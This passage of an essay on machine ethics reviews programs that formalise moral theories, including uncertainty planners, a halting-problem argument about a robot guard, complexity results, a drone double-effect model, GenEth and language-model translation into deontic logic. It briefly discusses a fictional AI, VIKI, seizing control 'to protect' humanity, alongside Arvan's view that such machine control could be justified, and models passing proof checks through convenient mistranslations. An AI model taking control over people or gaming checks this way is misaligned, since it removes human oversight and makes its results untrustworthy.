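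Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system. A student asks for help the night before an exam, and the system can use other students' records to identify which book is useful. If it recommends the book, the student has a 54 per cent chance of passing, against 30 per cent otherwise. But there is a 5 per cent chance that the other students will find out how the system used their data.

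| What matters | Recommend | Don't recommend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Also, discovery costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Also, discovery costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |
| Discovery matters immeasurably more than passing | – | – | Don't recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | – | – | Don't recommend |

The first three verdicts match the expected utilities shown. The fourth uses *utility classes*, in which any difference in a higher class outweighs every difference in a lower one. This avoids having to decide how many apples a holiday is worth, but it means that a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday beats a lifetime's supply of apples. Kolker and colleagues recognise that utility classes therefore need careful handling.

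In the last test, the two theories conflict. Every branch in which the system recommends the book breaks the rule about data, so recommending scores 0. Not recommending scores 0.3, because utilitarianism attacks it only if the student fails. The program therefore does not recommend the book. If the student were certain to fail without it, both actions would score 0 and the program would have no basis for choosing.

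Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method to plans with several steps. In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. If he waits, his probability of dying is 0.6 in each hour, so his probability of surviving both is 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting. A second theory forbids any chance of breaking the law, so it favours waiting.

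The designer can rank one theory above the other. If the theories rank equally, the planner scores each plan by adding up its probability, under each theory, of ending in an outcome open to attack. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total. If we compare only waiting and taking the insulin, waiting scores 0.84, because it is open to attack under utilitarianism whenever Hal dies. Taking the insulin scores 1, because it is always open to attack under the second theory. So Hal should wait, although he will probably die.

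The printed formula doesn't quite match this explanation, because it counts every attacking outcome separately. Waiting can turn out in three ways (Hal survives, dies in the first hour or dies in the second), so taking the insulin scores 3. Waiting still scores 0.84, since only one outcome attacks it, the one in which both live. But if the designer divided that outcome into four equally good versions, according to which room Carla was in, waiting would score 3.36 and Hal ought to take the insulin. The explanation in words gives the better rule, since under it the choice doesn't depend on which room Carla is in.

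In a larger version of the case, with ten-minute steps and the option of leaving Carla money, the planner took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues also let the designer set a budget for moral aims, because a business system that always chose the most ethical action might give to charity until the company went bankrupt.

### A verdict that no program can always reach

Deciding can be difficult even without uncertainty. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a choice in which the agent has all the relevant information and one option is clearly right, but no program can always work out which option that is.

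An engineer with a criminal past has written software to control a railway switch. A robot guard has the complete code and must decide whether to release her. Releasing her is obligatory if and only if no input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working. Otherwise, the robot ought to keep her in custody.

The argument relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can determine which will happen for every program and input. If such a program existed, we could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and predicts whether that program would finish if given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping otherwise. Given its own text, the contrary program would finish if and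 only if it didn't, which is impossible.

Englert and colleagues then show that a robot that always judged the engineer correctly could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *B* and any input *y*.
2. Write switch software that, when it receives a signal of length *n*, runs the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. If *B* finishes within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. If not, it does nothing harmful.
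4. This software is dangerous if and only if *B* eventually finishes on *y*.
5. So a robot that could always tell whether switch software is dangerous could always tell whether a program finishes. No program can do this.

The switch software always responds quickly, so requiring efficient code doesn't help. A robot that tries longer and longer signals will eventually find one that shows the software is dangerous, if it is, but will search forever if the software is safe. So a robot that holds the engineer until it has proved the software safe will hold some innocent engineers forever.

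The biconditional about the engineer is complete and consistent, so the argument shows that a theory can have both properties without being computable. But it assumes that the robot has to be right about every possible program and that the software has to be safe for signals of every length. A real switch has limited memory and will receive a limited number of signals before someone replaces it, so in principle a program could check them all, though this might take far too long. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

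The argument also assumes that what the robot ought to do depends on what the software would actually do. If it depends instead on the evidence, as in the revised version of Jackson's case, the robot may be right to release an engineer whose software has passed thorough tests, even if the software contains a hidden fault.

Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof of safety that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is straightforward, even though no program can find one in every case. The rule "install the software if and only if it comes with a valid proof" would exclude some safe software, but a robot could always apply it.

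*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws the much broader conclusion that the halting problem reveals a fundamental limitation in all artificial agents, because they can't determine in advance whether they will find a solution. This is true of only some problems. A program that compares the three options in the medicine case will finish, because it has only three totals to calculate. Turing proved that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but we can still know that a particular program will.

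### How quickly the work grows

Many moral questions that a program can answer in principle would take it too long in practice. Carson Reynolds published an early analysis of this problem in 2005. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives a much fuller one, using the standard classes of computer science:

- A problem is in **P** if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³.
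- A yes-or-no problem is in **NP** if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer.
- A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any such problem, but nobody has proved it.
- A yes-or-no problem is in **PSPACE** if a program can solve it with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input, however long it takes. The hardest of these problems are **PSPACE-complete**.

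Choosing the best of *n* actions is easy if we know what each would lead to, because a program only has to evaluate each one once. But agents can combine actions, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, as with two medicines that are each helpful but dangerous together. The table shows how many plans a consequentialist has to compare if no action occurs twice.

| Available actions | Plans of one or two actions | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, counting order |
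|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With 60 actions, a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 37 years to check them all, even if order made no difference. The problem is hard because the actions interact. If their benefits simply added up, the computer could choose every action with a positive benefit and finish at once.

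These figures assume that the agent already knows the outcome of every plan. An agent that maximises expected utility also has to work out probabilities, often from a network of causal links such as "rain makes the track slippery" and "a slippery track makes a collision more likely". Calculating an exact probability in an unrestricted network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Planning a fixed number of steps when some facts are hidden is PSPACE-complete. With no limit on the number of steps it is undecidable, so no program can always find the best plan. The doctor could maximise expected utility without knowing which drug was the cure, but in larger cases nobody can complete the necessary calculations.

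Rules are sometimes easier. A robot can check an action against a list of a hundred prohibitions in a hundred steps if it can immediately recognise whether each one applies. It is harder to find a course of action that satisfies many rules at once, such as "call the doctor or give the medicine" and "don't call the doctor or don't wake the patient". Deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of such rules was the first problem proved to be among the hardest in NP. Stenseke finds that rule-following also becomes intractable or undecidable when the rules are very general, when other agents respond strategically or when the robot has to reason in a powerful logic.

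Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows if a perfect machine has to find the best answer quickly in every case. But the results concern the worst cases, and a robot with four possible actions has at most 64 plans to compare. Some networks of causes, such as single chains, are also easy to handle. One could also accept an answer close enough to the best, though Stenseke points out that someone then has to justify how close is close enough. An approximation with half the value of the best option might be acceptable for planning meals but not for allocating ambulances.

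### A criterion need not be a procedure

Utilitarians commonly answer the complaint that nobody can apply their theory by distinguishing an account of what makes actions right from a procedure for deciding what to do. Similarly, it is true that the best share to buy is the one that will rise the most, but this would be poor advice to an investor. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew the distinction in 1971, and Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick also presented their principle as a standard and not as a strict procedure.

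Like Feldman's point that his principle isn't a procedure, the distinction protects utilitarianism from the complexity results. But a defender of actual utility still has to say that the sensible doctor in Jackson's case knowingly acts wrongly.

A designer also can't stop at the distinction, because a program is a procedure. She could use the criterion to choose one, since installing a program is itself an action with alternatives. Suppose a robot has to choose between options 1 and 2 in the medicine case, which produce totals of 14 and 12. It needs a few minutes to work out which total is higher, and the delay costs the patients 3 points. A program that calculates ends up with 11, while one that always divides medicine evenly gets 12 at once. A program that always gave most of the medicine to patient A would get 14 here, but would do badly whenever someone else needed it more. The designer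 may therefore do best to install the rule of dividing evenly, although it makes the robot choose a forbidden option in this case. (Professor Procrastinate's friend was in a similar position, since the best advice to him was false.)

The designer has more time than the robot and can test her program on simulated patients. But she doesn't know exactly which cases the robot will meet, so she has to estimate the expected utility of each program. She also can't compare every possible program. She can use the criterion to compare the few she has thought of, but it doesn't help her think of better ones.

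Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, accept that ethical theories explain what is right and why, and aren't meant as decision procedures. They propose that designers start from the risks in a particular setting instead. Their system uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A pain score of 7 out of 10 might count as "severe" to degree 0.6. One set of rules, written by experts, turns facts like these into a level of ethical risk, and another turns that level into a decision.

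Dyoub and Lisi can then check the rules automatically for gaps, contradictions, circularity and repetition. The first two checks resemble the tests of completeness and consistency and, like those tests, don't show that the rules are right. The experts also have to decide what counts as a risk and how serious it is, and they need a view about what is right to justify those decisions.

### Rules chosen by the criterion

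The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple rules such as "keep your promises". At the *critical* level, when they have the time and the facts, they use utilitarianism to choose those rules and to settle conflicts between them.

A two-level view differs from rule utilitarianism, on which the best rules determine which acts are right. On a two-level view, the act utilitarian biconditionals remain true, and the rules are only a means of acting well by that standard. In the earlier promise case, a rule utilitarian says that keeping the promise is right. A two-level utilitarian says that keeping it is wrong by one point, but that the robot should have a rule that makes it keep its promises, because a robot that recalculated whether to keep each promise would make worse mistakes.

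The robot also needs to know when to calculate instead of following the rules. It can't work this out each time, since deciding whether to calculate takes time too. The designer could give it a fixed trigger, such as a conflict between two rules or a threat to someone's life. This trigger is another rule, and she has to choose it the same way as the others.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. An agent with a fixed computing budget must choose how many individuals and relationships to represent separately (breadth, *b*) and how many steps ahead to look (depth, *H*). In the simplest model, the computation required is α*b* + β*bH*, where α and β are constants. With a large budget, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth. The agent's *regret* is the value of the best possible plan minus the value of the plan it chooses.

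In their example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. The moderator can penalise either the extremists alone or the connector as well. Higher numbers are better.

| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead does not foresee the later backlash and penalises all three, with a regret of about 0.32. One who looks further ahead but treats the three as a single group makes the same mistake, because grouping them rules out penalising only two.

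In this framework, rules save effort by excluding plans before the agent compares them. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million plans. If rules exclude five of the actions at each step, 15,625 plans remain. The rules may exclude the best plan, or leave no plan at all when the agent considers more people or looks further ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any ethical theory, and describe utilitarianism, contractualism and rule-based ethics as strategies that suit different conditions. But their measure of regret assumes that the best plan produces the most total welfare, with later welfare counting for less. A Kantian wouldn't accept that a ban on lying promises is a way to save computing time, and would measure a robot's mistakes differently. A designer who does accept the measure still can't calculate regret for a robot in a real hospital,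 because she would need to know the best possible plan. She can calculate it in a model with five people, but then has to judge how far the result applies to a ward with fifty.

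## Supplying the facts and fixing the meaning of the words

A program with unlimited time and a faultless theorem prover can still reach the wrong verdict if its premises are wrong. Some premises state facts, such as that a patient is in pain. Others specify what counts as harm, consent or happiness.

### Lights in an evacuation

Louise Dennis gives an example in her part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues. A smart home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending a harm even when the overall outcome is good. The household has to evacuate at night, so the home should turn on the lights. But if the designer has coded the electricity they use as a harm and as something the home intends, the program correctly concludes that the doctrine forbids turning them on, and the family has to find the stairs in the dark.

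Dennis concludes that the designer must code the power use as either unintended or harmless. Coding it as unintended may not be enough, because the doctrine also forbids using a harm as a means. The lamps don't shine without electricity, so the power use would probably count as a means under the double-effect program's test. Coding it as harmless solves both problems, but then the home has no ethical reason to turn off the lights in an empty room. It would be better to count power use as harmful only when nobody benefits from it, though the designer then has to define "benefits".

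Intention is harder to code than electricity. Dennis doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory account of what it means for a machine to foresee an outcome without intending it.

### What verification checks

Formal verification tests whether a formal description of a system satisfies a formally stated requirement. Dennis describes two main kinds. In deductive verification, one proves that the requirement φ follows from a logical description ψ of the system, written ⊢ ψ → φ. In model checking, one builds a finite model of the system, and a program checks every path through the model to see whether it satisfies φ.

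Suppose the requirement is that the lights come on whenever there is an evacuation at night. A model checker would find the path on which the alarm sounds and the lights stay off, which would lead the designer to the mistake about electricity. But if the only requirement is that the home never intends a harm, a home that leaves the lights off passes. And if the designer forgot to include evacuations in the model, the checker can't find the failure under either requirement, because no path contains an evacuation.

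Validation means checking that the requirements and the model are the right ones. Model checking can help, since it covers every path through a scenario, but it can't supply a scenario that nobody thought of. Dennis also recommends tests on standard sets of cases, though the existing sets are small and improvised. All four contributors to the paper agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring a system after its release are essential for now, because it is often hard to tell whether a principle applies to a concrete situation. This includes Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, who hope that one day only formally verified systems will be allowed to take actions with serious ethical effects.

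### A drone with two bad options

A designer makes many more judgements than the one about electricity. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) identify the judgements that went into their own program. In their main example, a military drone is flying to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it gets there, a missile takes off towards a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can either block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory under threat, or go on to destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians.

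The program describes each outcome with four facts: whether the civilians are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether it has reached its goal and whether the factory is safe. It then assesses both options under three theories.

| | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, if lives and goods can't be compared | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarianism, if lives rank above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
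| Duty-based ethics | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how one compares sets of facts |

In the second row, any fact about people, however minor, outweighs every fact about goods. The drone would therefore have to give up the factory to save one civilian from a bruise. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to questionable conclusions. The third row follows from their assumption, unexplained in the program, that both decisions are good in themselves.

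Double effect forbids blocking the missile because they list the drone's destruction as a harm and treat it as the means of saving the civilians. One could deny that it is a means, since a drone that survived the impact would have protected the civilians just as well. One could also remove it from the list of harms, and they themselves ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when human life is at stake. The remaining harms would be the missed goal and the threat to the factory. Neither helps save anyone, and they consider each proportionate to saving the civilians, so blocking the missile would be acceptable.

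The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on what "proportionate" means when there are several facts to compare. The harm to the civilians is the only bad effect, and the good effects are that the factory, the drone and the mission are all safe. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. They consider two rules:

- Each bad effect must be proportionate to at least one good effect. Destroying the launcher passes because of the factory.
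- For each good effect, at least one bad effect must be proportionate to it. Destroying the launcher fails because of the drone.

Under the second rule, destroying the launcher would pass if saving the factory were its only good effect. It fails only because it also does some other good, which is a strange result. The first rule is too lenient, because one large benefit can justify any number of harms as long as it outweighs each of them separately. Neither rule defines proportionality well, but a program can apply either without error.

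Bonnemains and colleagues note that a designer's views also enter when someone chooses and calibrates the sensors, decides which facts to include, and decides how far to trace the consequences and for whom. They argue that formalisation makes such judgements easier to locate, although it doesn't remove them. The example supports this, because the verdict on blocking the missile depends on one entry in a list, and a critic can say exactly which entry is wrong.

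### Preferences in a physical world

Bonnemains and colleagues labelled each fact "positive" or "negative" by hand. Caspar Oesterheld has tried to avoid such labels by defining a theory's central words in physical terms. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he argues that the best theory for machines is preference utilitarianism, on which we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. We would define what it is for any object to have a preference and leave the machine to find out what people prefer, instead of giving it a list of human values.

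Oesterheld attempts the definition in a separate paper, *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. It uses Bayesian inference, which calculates how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. Here the evidence is a physical description of the world, and the hypotheses are about what the objects in it prefer. For example, if a patient keeps pushing away a cup of tea, that raises the probability that she doesn't want it.

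A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 20 degrees also behaves as if it preferred a warmer room. Oesterheld accepts such results. He holds that preferences come in degrees, and that people have stronger ones than mice, mice have stronger ones than bacteria, and even objects we call inanimate may have weak ones. This avoids a sharp line between beings that matter and beings that don't. But the theory can't give verdicts until someone has assigned weights to these preferences, and small errors in the weights can change the verdicts. A person carries trillions of bacteria, so if each counted for slightly too much, the theory would imply that giving a patient an antibiotic is wrong.

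People often object to giving a powerful machine a simple principle because the machine might then do something nobody wants, such as killing people for their organs. Oesterheld replies that if nobody wants this, a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. But the five patients who need the organs may want it very much. The machine will refrain only if the opposing preferences are stronger in total. That is likely in a society that would live in fear of such a machine, but it doesn't follow from the theory alone.

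Oesterheld also argues that rival theories are hard to formalise. They typically rely on distinctions between direct and indirect consequences, between doing and allowing, and between what an agent intends and what it merely foresees. He thinks there is no coherent way to define these for every possible agent. We already identify actions by their consequences. There is nothing wrong with bending a finger, for example, unless it is on the trigger of a gun pointed at someone. So anyone who distinguishes killing from letting die has to separate some consequences from others, and a machine that doesn't think in chains of causes may have no way to do this.

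Oesterheld is wrong if he means that a program can't use notions such as treating something or someone as a means, since the double-effect and Kantian programs both use formal definitions of it. But these definitions work only within a model in which someone has already divided events into causes and effects, and rewording one equation changed a verdict in Lindner and Bentzen's program. So he is right that nobody has defined these notions for all agents and situations.

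Consequentialist programs depend on such choices too, such as the ranking of lives above goods in the drone case.

Oesterheld's other argument, which doesn't depend on formalisation, is that a machine's victims care about what happens to them and not about its intentions, just as nobody cares whether a thunderstorm means well. This is a good reason to judge machines by their results, but it gives us little reason to think that victims care *only* about results. For example, a patient may reasonably object to a robot reading her letters even if nothing bad comes of it.

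### Rigid terms, flexible terms and learned terms

Oesterheld remarks that people readily accept a command like "don't kill" because it leaves much of its meaning open, and that they stop agreeing once someone defines it precisely. The philosopher Marcus Arvan develops this difficulty into a trilemma in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*. He argues that things go badly wrong whether a programmer gives moral terms fixed definitions, lets the machine choose between interpretations, or has it learn the terms' meaning from human behaviour.

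Fixed definitions give verdicts that most people reject. A cautious programmer might interpret Kant's command never to treat people merely as a means as a ban on using force against anyone who isn't using force. A machine following this rule couldn't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. The programmer could add an exception for rescues, but people disagree about which exceptions to allow and about what words like "innocent" and "killing" mean.

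If the machine can choose between interpretations, it may choose a terrible one. Arvan's example is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004). A law forbids robots to allow human beings to come to harm, and VIKI interprets this as a reason to enslave humanity for its own protection. Arvan thinks that ruling out this interpretation in advance would sometimes be a mistake too. If temporary control by a machine were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone, he would consider it required.

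A machine that learns the meaning of moral terms by observing people will also learn from their bad behaviour. Arvan mentions a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal language from users in less than a day. He adds that it is hard to predict what such systems will learn, or to explain why they reached a particular decision.

An ethical theory gives no verdicts until someone fixes what its terms mean. This problem is familiar from "utility", "reasonably reject" and the description of maxims, and Arvan's case against fixed definitions partly repeats it. A definition isn't proved false because most people reject it, and a false verdict counts against a definition whether a person or a machine applies it.

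A machine will act on the definition in cases where a person would stop and reconsider. The danger is smaller for a system with limited tasks. A smart home needs a definition of "harm" that works for lights, locks and heating, and it doesn't matter much if that definition fails in a nuclear crisis.

Arvan would avoid the trilemma by giving machines the ability and the motive to imagine the past and future from different people's points of view. They would then aim to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community has worked out in public, and adjust as that range changes. This is roughly how tactful people behave. But a machine would still need a way to determine who belongs to the community, and what to do when it is deeply divided or collectively wrong.

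### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

One can also ask experts about particular cases and have a program find a principle that fits their answers. Anderson and Anderson (2015) do this in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* with GenEth, their program for analysing ethical dilemmas. GenEth continues their work on conflicts between Ross's *prima facie* duties.

Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. Five duties matter: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane, to respect the driver's autonomy, to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. For example, when a driver weaves in and out of her lane on an empty road, taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and leaving her in control scores −1, a difference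 of 2. The table gives these differences for six cases, each calculated as the better action's score minus the worse action's score.

| Situation | Better action | Differences in its favour | Differences against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy 2 | None |
| The driver weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road | Take control | Lane 2 | Autonomy 2 |
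| The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy 2, harm 2 | Speed limit 2 |
| The driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind | Take control | Collision 1, harm 4 | Autonomy 2 |
| The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | Speed limit 4 | Autonomy 2 |
| The driver hasn't begun to brake for a person in the road | Take control | Harm 2 | Autonomy 2 |

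GenEth starts from a principle on which all actions are equally good. It then makes the principle stricter, step by step, until it fits all the ethicists' verdicts and none of their opposites. If two cases have the same numbers but different verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale.

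The six cases produce the following principle. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it does better at staying in lane;
- it does better at preventing collisions;
- it does better at preventing imminent harm;
- it does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is at most one point worse at preventing harm;
- it is at most one point worse on each of four duties: lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

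In the hospital case, leaving the driver in control is better at preventing harm, so the third condition holds. Taking control does better on the speed limit, but it is two points worse at preventing harm, so the fourth condition fails. The principle therefore lets the driver speed to the hospital but not for fun.

Anderson and Anderson call the principle complete and consistent, but only in relation to the six training cases. In a new case, its conditions can conflict. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of her lane to miss him. The car could take control and steer back into the lane. Leaving the driver in control is preferable by the third condition because it better prevents harm, but taking control is preferable by the first because it better keeps the car in its lane. The system treats two actions as tied when each is preferable to the other, so it may take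 control and hit the child.

An ethicist who noticed this could add the case, and GenEth would revise the principle. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases don't cover everything a driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. But someone has to think of the case first, as with the evacuation that the designer left out of the model.

They tested principles from four areas: driving, reminders to take medicine, search and rescue, and whether a health worker should urge a patient to reconsider refusing treatment. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions each, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) agreed with the system. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with it.

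This is weaker evidence than it seems. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. The driving questions included only two new cases, one about mild speeding and one about braking for a bale of hay, and neither involves a conflict between lane-keeping and safety.

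Arvan adds that counting matches treats all mistakes as equally serious. VIKI, for example, probably agreed with people nearly all the time before deciding to enslave them. He also thinks the questions were too easy, and that the duties are less obvious than they look, since a driver can have good moral reasons for leaving her lane.

Anderson and Anderson would restrict machines to decisions on which ethicists agree. They expect agreement to be common in areas like driving and care for the elderly, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The restriction is sensible, but a self-driving car also has to recognise when a case falls outside the area of agreement, and GenEth's numbers don't include that information.

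### Language models as translators

In all these systems, a person turns the situation into numbers or formulas. Language models can read an ordinary description and write formulas, so they might be able to do this instead. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested a combination of language models and the proof software Isabelle. Each problem consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one gets from the premises to the conclusion, all in English. The procedure has four steps:

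1. A language model translates everything into formulas.
2. The software checks that the formulas are grammatical and that the premises don't contradict one another.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion from the premises and the explanation.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees which step failed and revises the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

In one problem, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that you should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, but he isn't competent, so his refusal doesn't express an autonomous choice. The reason to treat him remains, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him.

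Farjami and colleagues used the LogiKEy framework to study how much the choice of logic matters, comparing ordinary first-order logic with three deontic logics. The simplest of the three, KD, is standard deontic logic. The other two have special symbols for conditional duties, which makes them better suited to problems like Chisholm's. In KD, whatever is obligatory is permissible, so "you may submit the essay" follows from "you must submit the essay". In first-order logic, someone has to add that principle as a premise.

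The test set has 103 problems, of which 47 involve reasoning typical of bioethics, such as weighing conflicting reasons, and the rest involve more general reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model. GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a proof in 80 problems (77.67 per cent). KD also needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic led to fewer grammatical errors but also fewer proofs, although it did best on common-sense problems.

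The results show that a logic with built-in rules about duty helps a model produce explanations that Isabelle accepts, but not that the formulas mean the same as the English sentences, because none of the four steps compares the two. If a model mistranslates a premise in a way that helps the proof, the test still counts the problem as solved. Newer models would probably complete more proofs, but a higher score on this test still wouldn't show that their translations were accurate.

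Revising the explanation creates a further problem. In the fever case, the explanation establishes a *reason* to treat the patient, but the conclusion is that you *ought* to. One of the model's revisions was meant to connect the undercut reason against treatment more clearly to the obligation to treat. The premise "if there is a reason to do something and no reason not to, one ought to do it" would make that connection. But the premise is doubtful, since it makes every small kindness a duty when there is no reason against it. Isabelle would still accept the proof, and software that checks premises only for contradictions can't detect a false moral principle.

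*MoReBench* (2025) tests language models' moral reasoning in ordinary language. It pairs 1,000 scenarios with expert-written lists of points that good reasoning should include or avoid. A separate set of 150 cases tests whether models can reason within five theories, including act utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Scanlon's contractualism. The models tended to favour utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and their results on mathematics and coding tests poorly predicted their results on this one.

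This comes closer to testing whether a model understands a theory, because a model can't earn credit by adding a convenient premise. But a checklist measures only which considerations a model mentions. A model could mention every patient's objection in the medicine case and still choose an option that neither measure of the strongest objection supports. Testing whether models apply a deontic biconditional correctly would require both a version of the theory with fixed terms and cases whose verdicts follow from that version.

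### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) proposes using formal moral rules throughout a language model's development. It builds on "model raising", the idea that a model should acquire values together with its abilities instead of in a later stage of training. It adds explicit properties, such as truthfulness and privacy, that a program can check during training, in testing and when the system chooses an action.

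Each property has a priority. In one illustration, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ and selects the one with fewer violations there. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth would violate protection of life, while lying would violate only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie. Nobody has to write an exception to the rule against lying, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports the choice as undecided.

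This amounts to another set of deontic biconditionals, on which an action is permissible if and only if no alternative is preferable to it. The set is complete and consistent, but some of its verdicts are very implausible. The demonstration program records only whether an action endangers life, not how many lives it endangers. Suppose the attacker will kill five people if a robot tells the truth about where they are, and one other person if it lies.

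| | Tell the truth (five die) | Lie (one dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life (100) | Violated | Violated |
| Avoiding serious harm (90) | Violated | Violated |
| Truthfulness (50) | Satisfied | Violated |

The two options are equal until the program compares them on truthfulness, so it ranks telling the truth and letting five people die higher. Drechsler and Plump describe the scheme as intentionally simple and suggest that later versions could include quantities and probabilities.

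They also allow strict rules, which override all priorities. In the illustration, non-discrimination is strict but protection of life is not. They explain this with a case in which avoiding discrimination causes a minor inconvenience. The program would also reject discrimination if avoiding it led to a death, because it rejects any action that breaks a strict rule whenever an alternative breaks none. A hospital that wanted to vaccinate the oldest patients first would need to ensure that the program didn't classify this as discrimination.

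Drechsler and Plump state that any guarantee depends on the chosen properties and the description of the situation. In another of their examples, an assistant can either present the facts and let the user decide, or use misleading emotional pressure. The program ranks the honest approach higher, but only because its input already classifies the pressure as manipulation. If a language model supplied that input and classified the pressure as friendly encouragement, the two options would violate the same properties. The program would then report, correctly by its own rules, no ethical reason to prefer either.
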